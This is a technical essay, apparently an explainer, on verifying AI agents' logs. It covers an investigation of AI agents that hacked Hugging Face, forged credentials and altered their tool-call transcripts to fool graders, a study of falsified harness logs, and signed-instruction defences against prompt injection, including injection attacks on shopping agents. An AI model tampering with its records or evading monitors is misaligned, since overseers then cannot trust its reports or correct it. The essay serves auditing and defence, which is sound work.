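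The count of 96 is a minimum because the search missed at least one known case, by the agent that had founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat higher. They also concede that a good enough alteration might leave no trace in the transcript. But if agents had progressed from crude tests to perfect concealment, the researchers would expect to find some cases in between, and they found none. The timing also supports their view, because agents had little time to move from tests to serious use. The most advanced technique appeared on the morning of July 11, and many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running about 17 hours later.

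Agents also tried to change existing entries. Some edited or deleted logs on their own machines, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's system produced separately. The investigators saw no successful change to an earlier entry. However, when an agent's machine reset, the transcript lost its most recent activity, so an agent that deliberately triggered a reset could have erased the evidence of it. The investigators think this is unlikely because the agents discussed resets at length on the message board and kept failing to cause them.

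### Records that OpenAI chose and vouched for

OpenAI selected the first transcripts, about 285, by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search can miss anything the company doesn't yet know about. On the investigators' last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It found these by searching the tests from July 7 to 13 for the message board's name, a rule simple enough for the investigators to judge for themselves.

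OpenAI stated that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction. They write that OpenAI "attested" to this, but it was a company's statement about its own records, not remote attestation. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so readers see less than the investigators did.

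OpenAI also set the period, asking the reviewers to look only at July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators give the formal start as June 26, but virtually all their data came from July 7 or later.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in the output of a command. If an agent saw time $t_a$ at message $a$ and time $t_b$ at message $b$, then a message $k$ between them gets the time

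$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

An agent that saw 10:00 at message 40 and 10:10 at message 60 would have sent message 50 at about 10:05. To test this method, the investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test over-represents stretches where the method works well.

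The clock readings also came from tool results, a type of entry that agents had learned to alter. Wijk and colleagues report no forged clock readings, but their test couldn't have ruled them out. A better check is the list of 20 correct times they obtained from OpenAI, which their estimates matched to within a few minutes.

### Estimating how much was missing

The investigators estimated how complete the transcripts were by checking them against a message board that the agents had built inside Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. Artifactory stored the messages separately from the transcripts. The investigators drew 100 random messages from July 7–13, excluding pieces of files, and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one.

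| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

(The report's detailed breakdown of the six adds up to seven, which hardly affects the estimate.)

Since 99 of the messages seemed to come from agents in the set, Wijk and colleagues concluded that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. They could find the action itself for 93 of the messages, so they estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity. Most of the rest was activity by known agents that was missing from their transcripts, either because a transcript ended early or because of a reset. Losses from resets were 3–4%, according to a separate estimate.

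One hundred messages is a small sample, but it is enough to support these figures roughly. Suppose the agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages. The chance of failing to trace at most one message in 100 would then be

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.037$$

A share of 95% or less is therefore unlikely, but "well over 95%" is a best estimate, not a proven minimum. For the 93 messages, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97%. Both calculations assume that the search matched messages to agents correctly.

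The method had already been useful with the first 285 transcripts. Sampling suggested that they held only a minority of the relevant activity, and reading them more carefully would not have shown how much the other agents had done. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and then provided the larger set.

The estimate covers only activity on the board. An agent that took part without using the board would be missing from both the sample and the set. Agents also passed files to each other through outside services, although Wijk and colleagues believe these carried a small minority of the communication.

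Messages that an agent has deleted can't be sampled either. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but saw none succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the system behind the board by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents forged administrator credentials for Artifactory on July 13, so they may have been able to alter the board several days earlier. The investigators think material changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

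An investigator who traces messages back to transcripts can find omissions but not false entries. To find false entries, the investigator has to start from the log and look for each entry's effects elsewhere, as the Hearsay study did under controlled conditions. The furniture shop could look up 100 refunds from the payment service's records in the agent's log to find any that the log omits, then look up 100 refunds from the log in the payment records to find any that were never paid.

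### An analyst that was also a participant

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't query. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, including searching for altered tool calls and tracing the 100 messages. They estimate that this work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

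The model made serious mistakes. Its first search for deception missed the altered tool calls. The investigators found them in follow-up work on their last visit and then set up a dedicated search. In other work, the model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

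Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. This matters most for alterations the model didn't report, because a person can check the reported ones by reading the passage. The conclusion that no agent made subtle alterations depends on a model that had already missed obvious ones. Having another company's model read a random sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, because that model would have had no part in the attack.

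### OpenAI's statement about its logs

In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledges that the models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that "none of the attempts that we observed" to manipulate the record of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, write that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained outputs that agents had altered.

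The two accounts conflict only if graders and monitors see those transcripts, and OpenAI doesn't make clear whether they do. Its statement covers only attempts that it observed. The statement also appears in a passage about how the models gamed their tasks during training, although a mention of flags suggests that it covers the July tests too.

Both accounts could be true. Perhaps no automated reader saw the altered entries in July, since OpenAI apparently had no grader that read transcripts for these tests, and it writes that its current monitoring system would have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI may also have meant only changes to existing entries. The investigators agree on that point, and Redwood Research writes in its short summary that they didn't see agents successfully edit the source of the transcripts. But an agent can also get a false result into the log without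 editing existing entries, by making the system record the false result in the first place.

If OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, the statement is wrong. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader checking how agents obtained their flags would have used transcripts like the ones they read. This doesn't prove a contradiction, but OpenAI's wording is too reassuring, because a reader could easily conclude that the records of tool use were intact. The investigators couldn't settle the point because they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Both reports say that the agents were trying to deceive automated graders and rarely showed any interest in deceiving people.

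### How the agents signed their messages

The message board had no logins, so any agent could post under any name. Early on July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. Within the hour, an agent posted a public key under its own name and digitally signed a message, so that others could check later messages against the key.

By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and Wijk and colleagues counted 429 messages with a valid signature from one of them, less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board. But signing began on the last morning of the period, so the percentage is a poor guide to how common signing became.

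An invented example shows what these signatures could prove. An agent called Birch has been posting for days when the following messages appear.

| Time | Name | Signature | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Birch | None | Someone used the name Birch |
| 07:30 | Birch | Key 1, posted with the message | A holder of key 1 claims the name |
| 08:00 | Birch | Key 1 | A holder of key 1 wrote this message too |
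| 08:15 | Birch | Key 2, posted with the message | A holder of key 2 also claims the name |

The signature at 08:00 proves that whoever wrote the 07:30 message also wrote this one, as long as the private half of key 1 has stayed secret. It doesn't prove that the writer is the agent that had been posting as Birch before 07:30. If an impostor posted key 1, the impostor's signatures would all be valid, and the real Birch would look like the impostor when it appeared with key 2. Ash's check of the user ID in the first Discord channel had the same limit.

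Key 1 could have proved its holder's identity only if someone who already knew which agent was Birch had vouched for the key. The harness could have done this by signing each agent's key when it started the agent. On the message board, the only basis for trust was the agent's own first claim to the name.

A signature also protects only the agents that check it. One agent verified the first signed message and two later ones. Another considered verifying a signature, apparently didn't do so, and then told the board it had acted on a signed authorisation.

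The signatures also helped the investigators, because nobody without the key could have reworded a signed message before OpenAI copied the board, though an administrator could still have deleted it. To find out who had written a message, the investigators matched it to a transcript. This made them confident that a name on the board usually belonged to a single agent. They never found the agent that introduced signing, so although its signature could be checked, they couldn't say which run had produced it.

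### Whether these logs were an audit trail

The transcripts did not meet the standards for an audit trail set by Schneier and Kelsey or by Crosby and Wallach. Agents could interfere with the system that reported tool results, and resets deleted entries. The investigators relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had changed the transcripts since, and they found no signs of tampering themselves. They had no fingerprint held by an outsider since July to compare the transcripts against.

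Investigators could still establish the main finding, that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because it also rests on records kept by other companies. A few false tool results couldn't have made those records agree with OpenAI's. OpenAI says its staff found Hugging Face credentials on July 20 among files that the agents had stored with another company. After OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same storage account. The transcripts show agents losing access on July 13, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

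A claim that a particular agent ran a particular command is much weaker if the only evidence is that agent's transcript. The investigators' conclusions also extend only to July 13. They had no transcripts from the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and that break-in could have given agents new ways to edit the logs.

Signing each tool-call record would have helped only if the signing program and its key had been out of the agents' reach. Some agents had taken control of part of the system that carried out their tool calls, and a signing program in the same place could have signed their false results. A network gateway outside the agents' machines would be a safer place for the signing program, and its records could show which outside servers an agent had contacted, but not what a command had done on the agent's own machine.

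## The Hearsay study: checking an agent's log against a second record

The Hugging Face investigators could check parts of OpenAI's transcripts because a message board and several companies happened to have their own records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set up a second record on purpose and measured what it revealed about incomplete or false logs. The paper calls a log "hearsay" if the harness wrote all of it, because such a log gives an auditor no independent evidence of the run.

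The Hearsay study used five open-source harnesses for coding agents: aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent. In the main experiment, each harness ran 14 tasks twice with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, making 140 runs in total. Each task gave the agent seven minutes to repair a fault in a program. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems.

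### What sixteen harnesses keep

The researchers also audited the source code of 16 harnesses, including these five and Codex, and found none with a log that an outsider could check against something the harness hadn't written. Three kept an append-only audit log, but an outsider would still have to trust the harness that wrote it. Fourteen either kept no lasting session record or rewrote or deleted their records in normal operation, so part of a session's history can disappear without any tampering.

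Claude Sonnet 5 scored each harness three times and had to cite a file and line for every score. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the audit and also found no such log. Two people re-judged 33 scores on other properties and agreed with 26 of them, slightly below the researchers' 80% minimum. Hardly any of the human checking concerned outside verification, so the result depends almost entirely on how models read the code. It also doesn't cover Claude Code, whose source isn't public, or recorders that an operator might add around a harness.

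SWE-agent's logs were missing some tool calls that nobody had deliberately removed. GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in 28 runs, and the saved logs lacked 37 of them, from 19 runs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model made several at once, and 14 because they included a setting it doesn't accept. The other two remain unexplained. SWE-agent told the model about both kinds of rejection in its next request, but saved neither the calls nor the rejections in the log.

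If the furniture shop's harness worked this way and the model requested two refunds at once, no money would move. But an auditor checking whether the agent had ever tried to overpay a customer could get the wrong answer. In another run, SWE-agent stored its own timeout message under the assistant label, which is accidental agent impersonation. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 395 unaltered logs had a missing model output or a wrong label that could mislead a reader.

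### A false log with a valid hash chain

The Hearsay study modified aider to test whether a hash chain would expose a harness that falsifies its log during a run. In 14 runs, the modified aider left the model's first reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model hadn't written, in which the agent claimed to have rerun the tests and seen them all pass. The agent had not rerun the tests. The hash chain over aider's log verified in all 28 runs.

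The toy chain for the refund log shows why. Changing $500 to $5,000 produced the fingerprint 233, which exposed the change because the log already contained 718. If the harness had written $5,000 originally, the log would have contained 233 instead, the payment service would have stored 59 as the chain's last value, and the false log would have matched it. Crosby and Wallach describe the usual guarantee, called forward integrity, as covering only events from before the logger became dishonest. The modified aider was dishonest from the start, so forward integrity would have covered none of its events.

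Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool, recommends that an outside party regularly store the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. This check wouldn't have exposed the modified aider either, because both values would have come from a log that was false from the start.

### How well readers spotted altered logs

The Hearsay study tested whether a careful reader could notice, without a second record, that something was wrong with a log. The researchers took 115 logs and made an altered copy of each by deleting, rewriting or inventing one message or tool output. Three models read the altered and clean copies separately. Twenty people also took part. Three of them read each copy, and the majority decided the answer.

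| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive because it also flagged two in five clean logs. The researchers had replaced repeated text with placeholders to shorten the logs, and this raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points.

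Claude has the best balance, but even its rates would be hard to use in an audit where few logs are false. If 1% of logs have been altered, the chance that a log it flags is one of them is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.487}{0.01 \times 0.487 + 0.99 \times 0.052} \approx 0.09$$

An auditor with 1,000 such logs would investigate about 56 to find five of the ten altered ones. With Gemini, the auditor would investigate about 420 to find eight or nine of them.

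The researchers also tuned the alterations to Claude, revising their editing program until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Claude might do better against a less skilled forger. Newer models might also do better, but if two runs differ only in something the harness didn't record, their logs can be identical, and no reader could tell them apart.

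Claude caught additions to the aider logs more reliably than omissions. When asked directly whether each log was faithful, it rejected all 14 with the invented paragraph but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also rejected 5 of 13 honest logs. The invented paragraph was suspicious because it mentioned a test run for which the log showed no output, while a missing reply leaves less to notice.

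Readers could use a log to diagnose a fault, however. Given the log, the failing test's output and the final code changes, Claude correctly identified the program's fault in 91% of the main runs, compared with 64% without the log. But the models overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. They labelled each passage they cited as either corroborated or the agent's own account. Claude labelled 87% of its citations corroborated, but only 69% were corroborated under the researchers' rule. For Gemini, the figures were 96% and 41%. Even the rule was generous, because tool output counted as corroborated although the harness itself had copied it into the log. Only 16–22% of the models' citations pointed to material from outside the harness.

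### Comparing the two records

The study's outside ledger collects information at points that the harness has to use to do its work.

1. Every request to the model goes through a proxy, a program that passes messages on and keeps copies. From the copies, a recorder extracts the model's replies, its tool calls and the tool results that the harness sends back.
2. A trace at the level of the operating system lists the programs that started and the files that changed.
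3. Another program copies the harness's log each time it grows, so a later edit to the log won't match the copy.
4. All of this goes into a database table that accepts new rows but refuses changes to old ones. A hash chain links the rows, and a public timestamping service dates its latest fingerprint.

The copies of the log exposed all 115 later alterations, as they had to, since each altered log differed from its copy. Finding entries that were false when the harness wrote them requires the model traffic. If $W$ is the set of messages and tool calls in the ledger's record of that traffic, and $R$ is the set in the harness's log, then

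$$\text{omissions} = W \setminus R, \qquad \text{additions} = R \setminus W$$

The omission check looks for each ledger item in the log. The reverse check, as Dai and colleagues call it, looks for each log item in the ledger. A simplified refund log shows what each check would find.

| Ledger of model traffic | Harness's log | Check that finds the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call: refund $4,800 | Tool call: refund $4,800 | None, because they match |
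| Reply: the customer has no receipt | No entry | Omission check |
| No entry | Reply: I confirmed the order with the warehouse | Reverse check |
| Tool call: refund $300 | Tool call: refund $30 | Both |

When the researchers repeated the comparison on the 28 false aider logs, the omission check found all 14 missing replies and the reverse check found all 14 invented paragraphs.

A harness may legitimately log something that it never sends to the model, such as the result of the last tool call before a run ends. An early version of the reverse check flagged 52 of 95 clean logs when it read them on their own. The researchers then wrote exemptions for such entries, based on where an entry occurs and how it relates to the rest of the traffic. They dropped a draft exemption that relied on certain phrases, because a forger could include those phrases in a false entry.

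Where the recorder sits matters as much as the comparison. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes recorders that attach to a harness and receive the events it emits, with the log store and signing key out of the agent's reach. This protects the log from the agent, but if the harness skips an event, the recorder can miss it too. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent witnesses for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegated tasks. Each witness numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering, but an action that doesn't pass a witness would leave no gap.

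### Results on new logs

For their most convincing test, the researchers fixed the matching rules and exemptions in advance to avoid fitting them to the test logs, and published a fingerprint of the file containing them before the first run. They then ran aider, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, collected 84 clean logs, and made altered copies of 66 of them.

The two checks found 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The rewrite they missed made a failed test appear to have passed. The false result was the last tool output in the log and was exempt because the harness had never sent that output to the model.

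The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean logs. With a sample this small, the actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 4%, or perhaps higher because the runs repeated the same 14 tasks. The omission check reported gaps in 15 clean logs, all from SWE-agent, and those logs were in fact missing tool calls.

A check that never flags anything would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers tested the reverse check on clean logs paired with the wrong ledgers. It flagged all 199 logs when the ledger came from a different task, and all 190 when the ledger came from another run of the same task. They later ran cline and opencode under the same rules, and the check flagged none of the 56 clean logs.

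In a separate test, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations in logs from all five harnesses running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers hadn't used these logs to write the matching rules, but they added exemptions after reading some of them, which makes the false-alarm rate disputable.

| Exemptions applied | Clean logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|
| The three named before the researchers read any of these logs | 37 of 115 (32%) |
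| All seven | 1 of 115 (0.9%) |

The lower figure is too favourable, because the researchers wrote some exemptions to remove alarms in these same logs. But 27 of the 37 alarms came from one harmless feature of SWE-agent, the result of its final submission, and the exemption for that feature worked on the later runs with GPT-5.5. The 32% is therefore a better guide for an operator using a harness that nobody has studied, and the results on the 84 logs are a better guide for a harness whose normal behaviour is known.

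The researchers also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it try to add a false entry to each of 100 logs without detection. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded. All 35 attempts that reused something the agent's model had really written got past the original check, which required only that the words occur somewhere in the ledger. A harness could therefore repeat a genuine $200 refund call to make it look as though the agent had requested two refunds. A stricter rule, written after the first 50 attempts, caught all 19 reuses in the next 50, but it also increased false alarms on cline's logs from none to 2 of 21.

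### When the harness misleads the model as well

If the harness logs a false tool result and sends the same one to the model, comparing the log with model traffic can't reveal it, because the two records agree. To test this case, the researchers modified mini-SWE-agent to change a failed test's result to a pass before it reached the model or the log.

The operating-system trace could expose the change because it recorded exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish. A test program returns zero if the tests pass and another number if they fail. The harness falsified a result in 11 of 14 runs. Comparing the log with the exit codes caught all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The deception did less damage than the researchers had predicted, since the model still repaired the fault in 12 of the 14 runs.

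An exit code can't be used to verify the rest of a program's output. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' transcripts appear to have matched what the models received, so a ledger of model traffic would have matched the altered entries too. Exit codes wouldn't necessarily have helped with the command that should have printed "REAL", because a command can print the wrong word and still finish normally. Similarly, the ledger can confirm that the furniture shop's payment program finished without an error, but not that the customer received $4,800.

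### Who controls the ledger

In the first version of the setup, the harness and the outside recorder used the same database account, so a harness could have added false rows to the ledger under the recorder's name. None of the five did. For the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers gave the harness and the recorder separate accounts and blocked all of the harness's network connections except those to the proxy. No connection got around the block. In an earlier rerun of the aider test, the block kept aider from downloading its list of models, which caused it to cut the model's answers short. The researchers discarded those runs, set the length limit by hand and got the same results as before.

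This separation doesn't restrain the operator, who owns the database and can remove its protections. Dai and colleagues assume the operator is honest. In the refund case, however, the shop's manager changes $500 to $5,000 to hide an overpayment. If the shop runs its own ledger, he may be able to change that too. The public timestamp would help only if the auditor had a copy of the original.

The model's provider may have a copy that the manager can't rewrite. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls within 24 hours. The inputs and outputs matched the proxy's records exactly, and the checks gave the same results with either source. The copies also show what text the model had received at a given step, which a log often doesn't. If the manager changed both the log and the ledger, the provider's copy would still contain the $500 limit.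 The study didn't test this case, so the match shows that the copies are accurate but not that they would always be available.

Whether these copies are available depends partly on the operator. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, the service returns only calls that the customer made with a storage setting switched on. A customer can also delete a stored copy, according to MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::chat completions completion id*, the documentation for a software library. In the later runs, OpenAI returned copies of 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. Every returned copy matched the proxy's record, but the researchers had no outside copy of the remaining calls.

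A missing copy therefore doesn't prove that a call never happened. An auditor who wants to rely on these copies should arrange for storage before a dispute starts and retrieve them directly from the provider, because if the shop's manager supplies the file, the auditor has to trust him again.

### Cost and scope

The ledger's overhead is low enough for many uses. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the information it needed took up 1.08 times as much space as the harness's log, including a full copy of that log. In practice it used 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their entire log at every step and the recorder saved each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. An operator would also have to maintain a short set of matching rules for each harness (15 to 26 lines per format).

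The results come from a preprint about short coding tasks. Nobody has yet shown that the checks would work as well for an agent that serves customers for months, which would have a longer history, more tools and perhaps several models. The test of a harness that wrote a false log during the run used only aider, and each run had just one missing reply or one added paragraph. The researchers did register their later experiments and predictions in advance, and they list the predictions that failed, which makes selective reporting less of a concern.

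### Instructions that the ledger can't verify

The reverse check covers the model's words, its tool calls and its tool results, but not prompts, because the harness assembles them and the ledger doesn't record where their text came from. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who knew the rules would put false text in a prompt, and that the omission check wouldn't find it either.

Line 3 of the refund log, which raises the limit to $5,000, is this kind of text. If the proxy's copy of the request is intact, it could show that the model received line 3 before it requested the refund, which would rule out someone adding the line afterwards. But the copy would look the same whether the manager set the limit, a thief used his password or the harness copied the sentence from an order note. The provider's copy wouldn't identify the writer either, because the provider receives the text from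 the harness with the system label already attached. To show that the operator wrote line 3, an auditor needs evidence from before the text reached the harness.

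## Signed operator instructions

An operator, such as the furniture shop's manager, can create that evidence by signing an instruction before the harness receives it. A program can then reject a limit increase that the harness copied from an order note, because it lacks the manager's signature. Designs based on this idea differ mainly in whether they check the signature before the text reaches the model or before an action goes ahead.

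### Why the model can't check signatures itself

Verifying a signature takes an exact calculation on every byte of the text, which a language model doesn't do when it reads a message. Real and invented signatures both look like long strings of random characters, so the model can't reliably tell them apart. It could call a tool to do the calculation, but an attacker's text might make it skip the call or ignore the result. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023) noted that models can't sign or verify, and moved both jobs to a separate program.

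*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) describes an attempt to do without the calculation. Software replaces "delete" in an authorised user's commands with an invented word, "toeowx", and the model issues a working deletion command only when it sees that word. A stranger's email telling the model to delete files would use the ordinary word, so it would produce an error. None of the simulated attacks on two models succeeded, but one model failed to carry out 13% of the genuine commands in one of the four test groups and 27% in another.

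Despite its name, the method uses a password, "toeowx", instead of a signature, which would cover only one exact text. Anyone who sees the password once, for example in a log, can put it in a new command and authorise the deletion of anything.

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses real digital signatures. Software wraps each passage of a prompt in a "fence" that labels the passage with its source, type and trust rating, then signs the passage and labels together. A gateway program between the application and the model checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. The model doesn't check signatures and only has to follow the trust ratings. Signing and checking took 2.24 milliseconds per request. *A2AS* (2025) similarly has software validate tagged prompts before the model processes them.

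Peh tried 300 injections on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 260 succeeded without fences, and none succeeded with fences and an instruction to ignore commands in untrusted passages. This is weak evidence that the signatures helped, because the same labels and instruction might have worked just as well unsigned, which Peh didn't test. The signatures mattered only in one further test, where the gateway rejected a forged fence.

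A fence also can't stop the model from following an order note that the harness has labeled correctly. The note would have a valid signature and the rating "untrusted", but the model may misattribute the text and follow it anyway. Stopping the payment then requires a check after the model has decided to make it.

### From an instruction to a payment

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, put the decisive check at the tool. They accept that an attacker may mislead the model, and ask only whether each action stays within what someone authorised. Because an agent turns one instruction into many smaller ones as it works, their design makes each of these a signed object:

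$$P = (\text{text}, \text{id}, \text{parent}, \text{policy}, \sigma)$$

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(H(\text{text} \,\|\, \text{id} \,\|\, \text{parent} \,\|\, \text{policy} \,\|\, \text{metadata}),\; K_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

The "parent" field identifies the instruction that this one came from, and "policy" lists what it permits. The software joins the fields, computes their hash $H$ and signs the hash with the secret key $K_{\text{agent}}$. Changing the wording, the parent or the policy invalidates the signature. The refund case might produce three such objects.

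| ID | Text | Parent | Refund limit in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handle this customer's request | None | $200 |
| 2 | Look up the cancelled order | 1 | $200 |
| 3 | Refund $4,800 to the customer | 2 | $200 |

Each derived instruction includes the text, ID and signature of its parent and of the root, the instruction that started the task. This keeps each instruction small however long the chain becomes. But an instruction ten steps down includes details of only the ninth step and the root, so an auditor needs stored copies of the others to follow the whole chain.

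The key in the formula belongs to the agent, even for the root. The root's signature therefore shows that the agent's software accepted the instruction from a logged-in user, not that the manager signed it. In a companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), the system comes closer to an operator's signature by issuing each user a temporary key after login.

The design also protects the context, meaning the conversation history and earlier results. It links them in a hash chain:

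$$H_{n+1} = \text{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma_{\text{invocation}} \,\|\, \text{result})$$

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and $\sigma_{\text{invocation}}$ is the signature on the request that produced the result. If someone adds "Approved by the manager" to a saved conversation, no signed request corresponds to that line and the chain no longer verifies. Tools also sign their results, so a harness would need the payment tool's key as well as its own to change a declined payment into an accepted one. But in *Authenticated Workflows*, the checking code runs inside the application by default, so an operator who wants this protection should keep the tool's key outside the application.

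### What the policy check forbids

Before a tool runs, a program called a policy enforcement point looks up the caller's public key in a trusted registry and verifies the signature. It then combines the policies of the instruction, the tool and the organisation. An action needs permission from all three, and one prohibition is enough to block it. Where they set different numerical limits, the strictest applies. If the order note leads the agent to write an instruction with a $5,000 limit, the effective limit is

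$$\min(\$200, \$5{,}000) = \$200$$

The payment tool refuses the $4,800 refund, even though the model acted on the note and the agent's software signed the request. The forged increase fails because a derived instruction can only tighten the policy it inherits.

The same rule would block a genuine increase if the manager sent it partway through the task. He would have to issue a new root instruction or change the shop's stored policy. This is less convenient than Anthropic's arrangement, in which a later system message overrides an earlier one, but it prevents anything in the conversation from raising the limit.

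The paper's pseudocode for the enforcement point omits three checks that the paper describes. It verifies the caller's signature and compares the requested resource with the allowed and denied lists, but it does not check numerical limits, follow the links back to the root or compare sequence numbers. A shop that implemented only the pseudocode would approve the $4,800 refund, because refunds are on the allowed list.

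### How far the tests support the guarantee

Rajagopalan and Rao claim "deterministic" protection, meaning that an attacker would have to break the cryptography rather than find clever wording. They report that the system detected 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms and added 1.8% overhead. They devised all 24 attack variants listed in the appendix, where one heading still has a placeholder instead of a summary of the variants. They don't give the number of trials or legitimate requests, and promise full results upon acceptance.

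Even if the 24 variants were a random sample of real attacks, detecting all of them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 12%, because a method with that miss rate would still catch all 24 about 5% of the time ($0.88^{24} \approx 0.05$). They are not a random sample, so the true miss rate could be higher.

Several of the listed defences aren't cryptographic either. The appendix's defences against all five attacks that rephrase a forbidden request rely on software that judges meaning. In one case, three language models vote on whether the request seeks passwords. The design was supposed to make clever wording useless, but an attacker can still try to mislead those models with it. The paper labels this layer "advisory".

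*Authenticated Workflows* reports the same perfect result on 174 test cases, but these are 18 attack variants repeated across different agent frameworks and settings. It also assumes that attackers can't tamper with the checking code. OpenAI's agents took control of part of the system that carried out their tool calls, so this assumption can fail. A payment service that runs its own check would still be protected.

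Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a similar external check in a simulated file system. The check rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no agent removed a file that its token (a signed permission for particular files) didn't cover. Leong describes this as evidence that the code works, not as an estimate of how well it would resist a determined attacker. Leong released no code or data, so others can't yet verify the result.

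Rajagopalan and Rao can therefore defend only a conditional claim, that an unsigned or altered instruction can't authorise an action if the keys are safe, the checking code is intact and the policy is right. They acknowledge that the system enforces bad policies as strictly as good ones, and that it doesn't prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

### A signed order to follow an email

Suppose the shop's supplier cancels a batch of furniture and emails the terms for compensating customers. The manager signs an instruction to the agent: "Follow the supplier's email for this order, up to $5,000." The supplier offered $300, but an attacker has edited the email to include an instruction to refund $4,800.

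The agent reads the email and requests the refund. Its request has a valid signature and a link to the manager's order, and the amount is below the limit. The hash chain verifies because the agent did receive the email. A program that compares the refund with the root instruction would probably approve it too, since the agent followed the email as the manager had told it to.

Leong found the same gap. A deputy (a party acting on delegated authority) with a valid token induced deletions within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials. Each time, the check allowed the deletions as designed, because the token permitted them.

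It isn't clear that the sentence in the email counts as a prompt injection, and the same is true of the cases of delegated authority that Russinovich left out of his defence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an indirect injection as a command from an unauthorised source that leads to an action outside the authorised task. The fraud fits this definition if the manager authorised only what the supplier had written in the email, but not if the manager authorised the email as it arrived.

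Agent payment systems have the same problem. AP2, Google's protocol for agents that shop, records a purchase in signed documents called mandates. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a version in which the mandates cover the user's intent, the cart and the payment. But the merchant writes the product descriptions that the agent reads before it fills the cart. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier security test of AP2, warned that correct signatures don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

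Louck and colleagues tested three attacks through product descriptions on Gemini Flash-Lite models.

| Effect on the agent | Success rate | Can a check of the records catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches another user's payment details | 90% | Yes |
| Fills a cart that doesn't match what the user saw | 56% | Yes |
| Chooses a more expensive product because of a claim about stock or product history | 73.3% | No |

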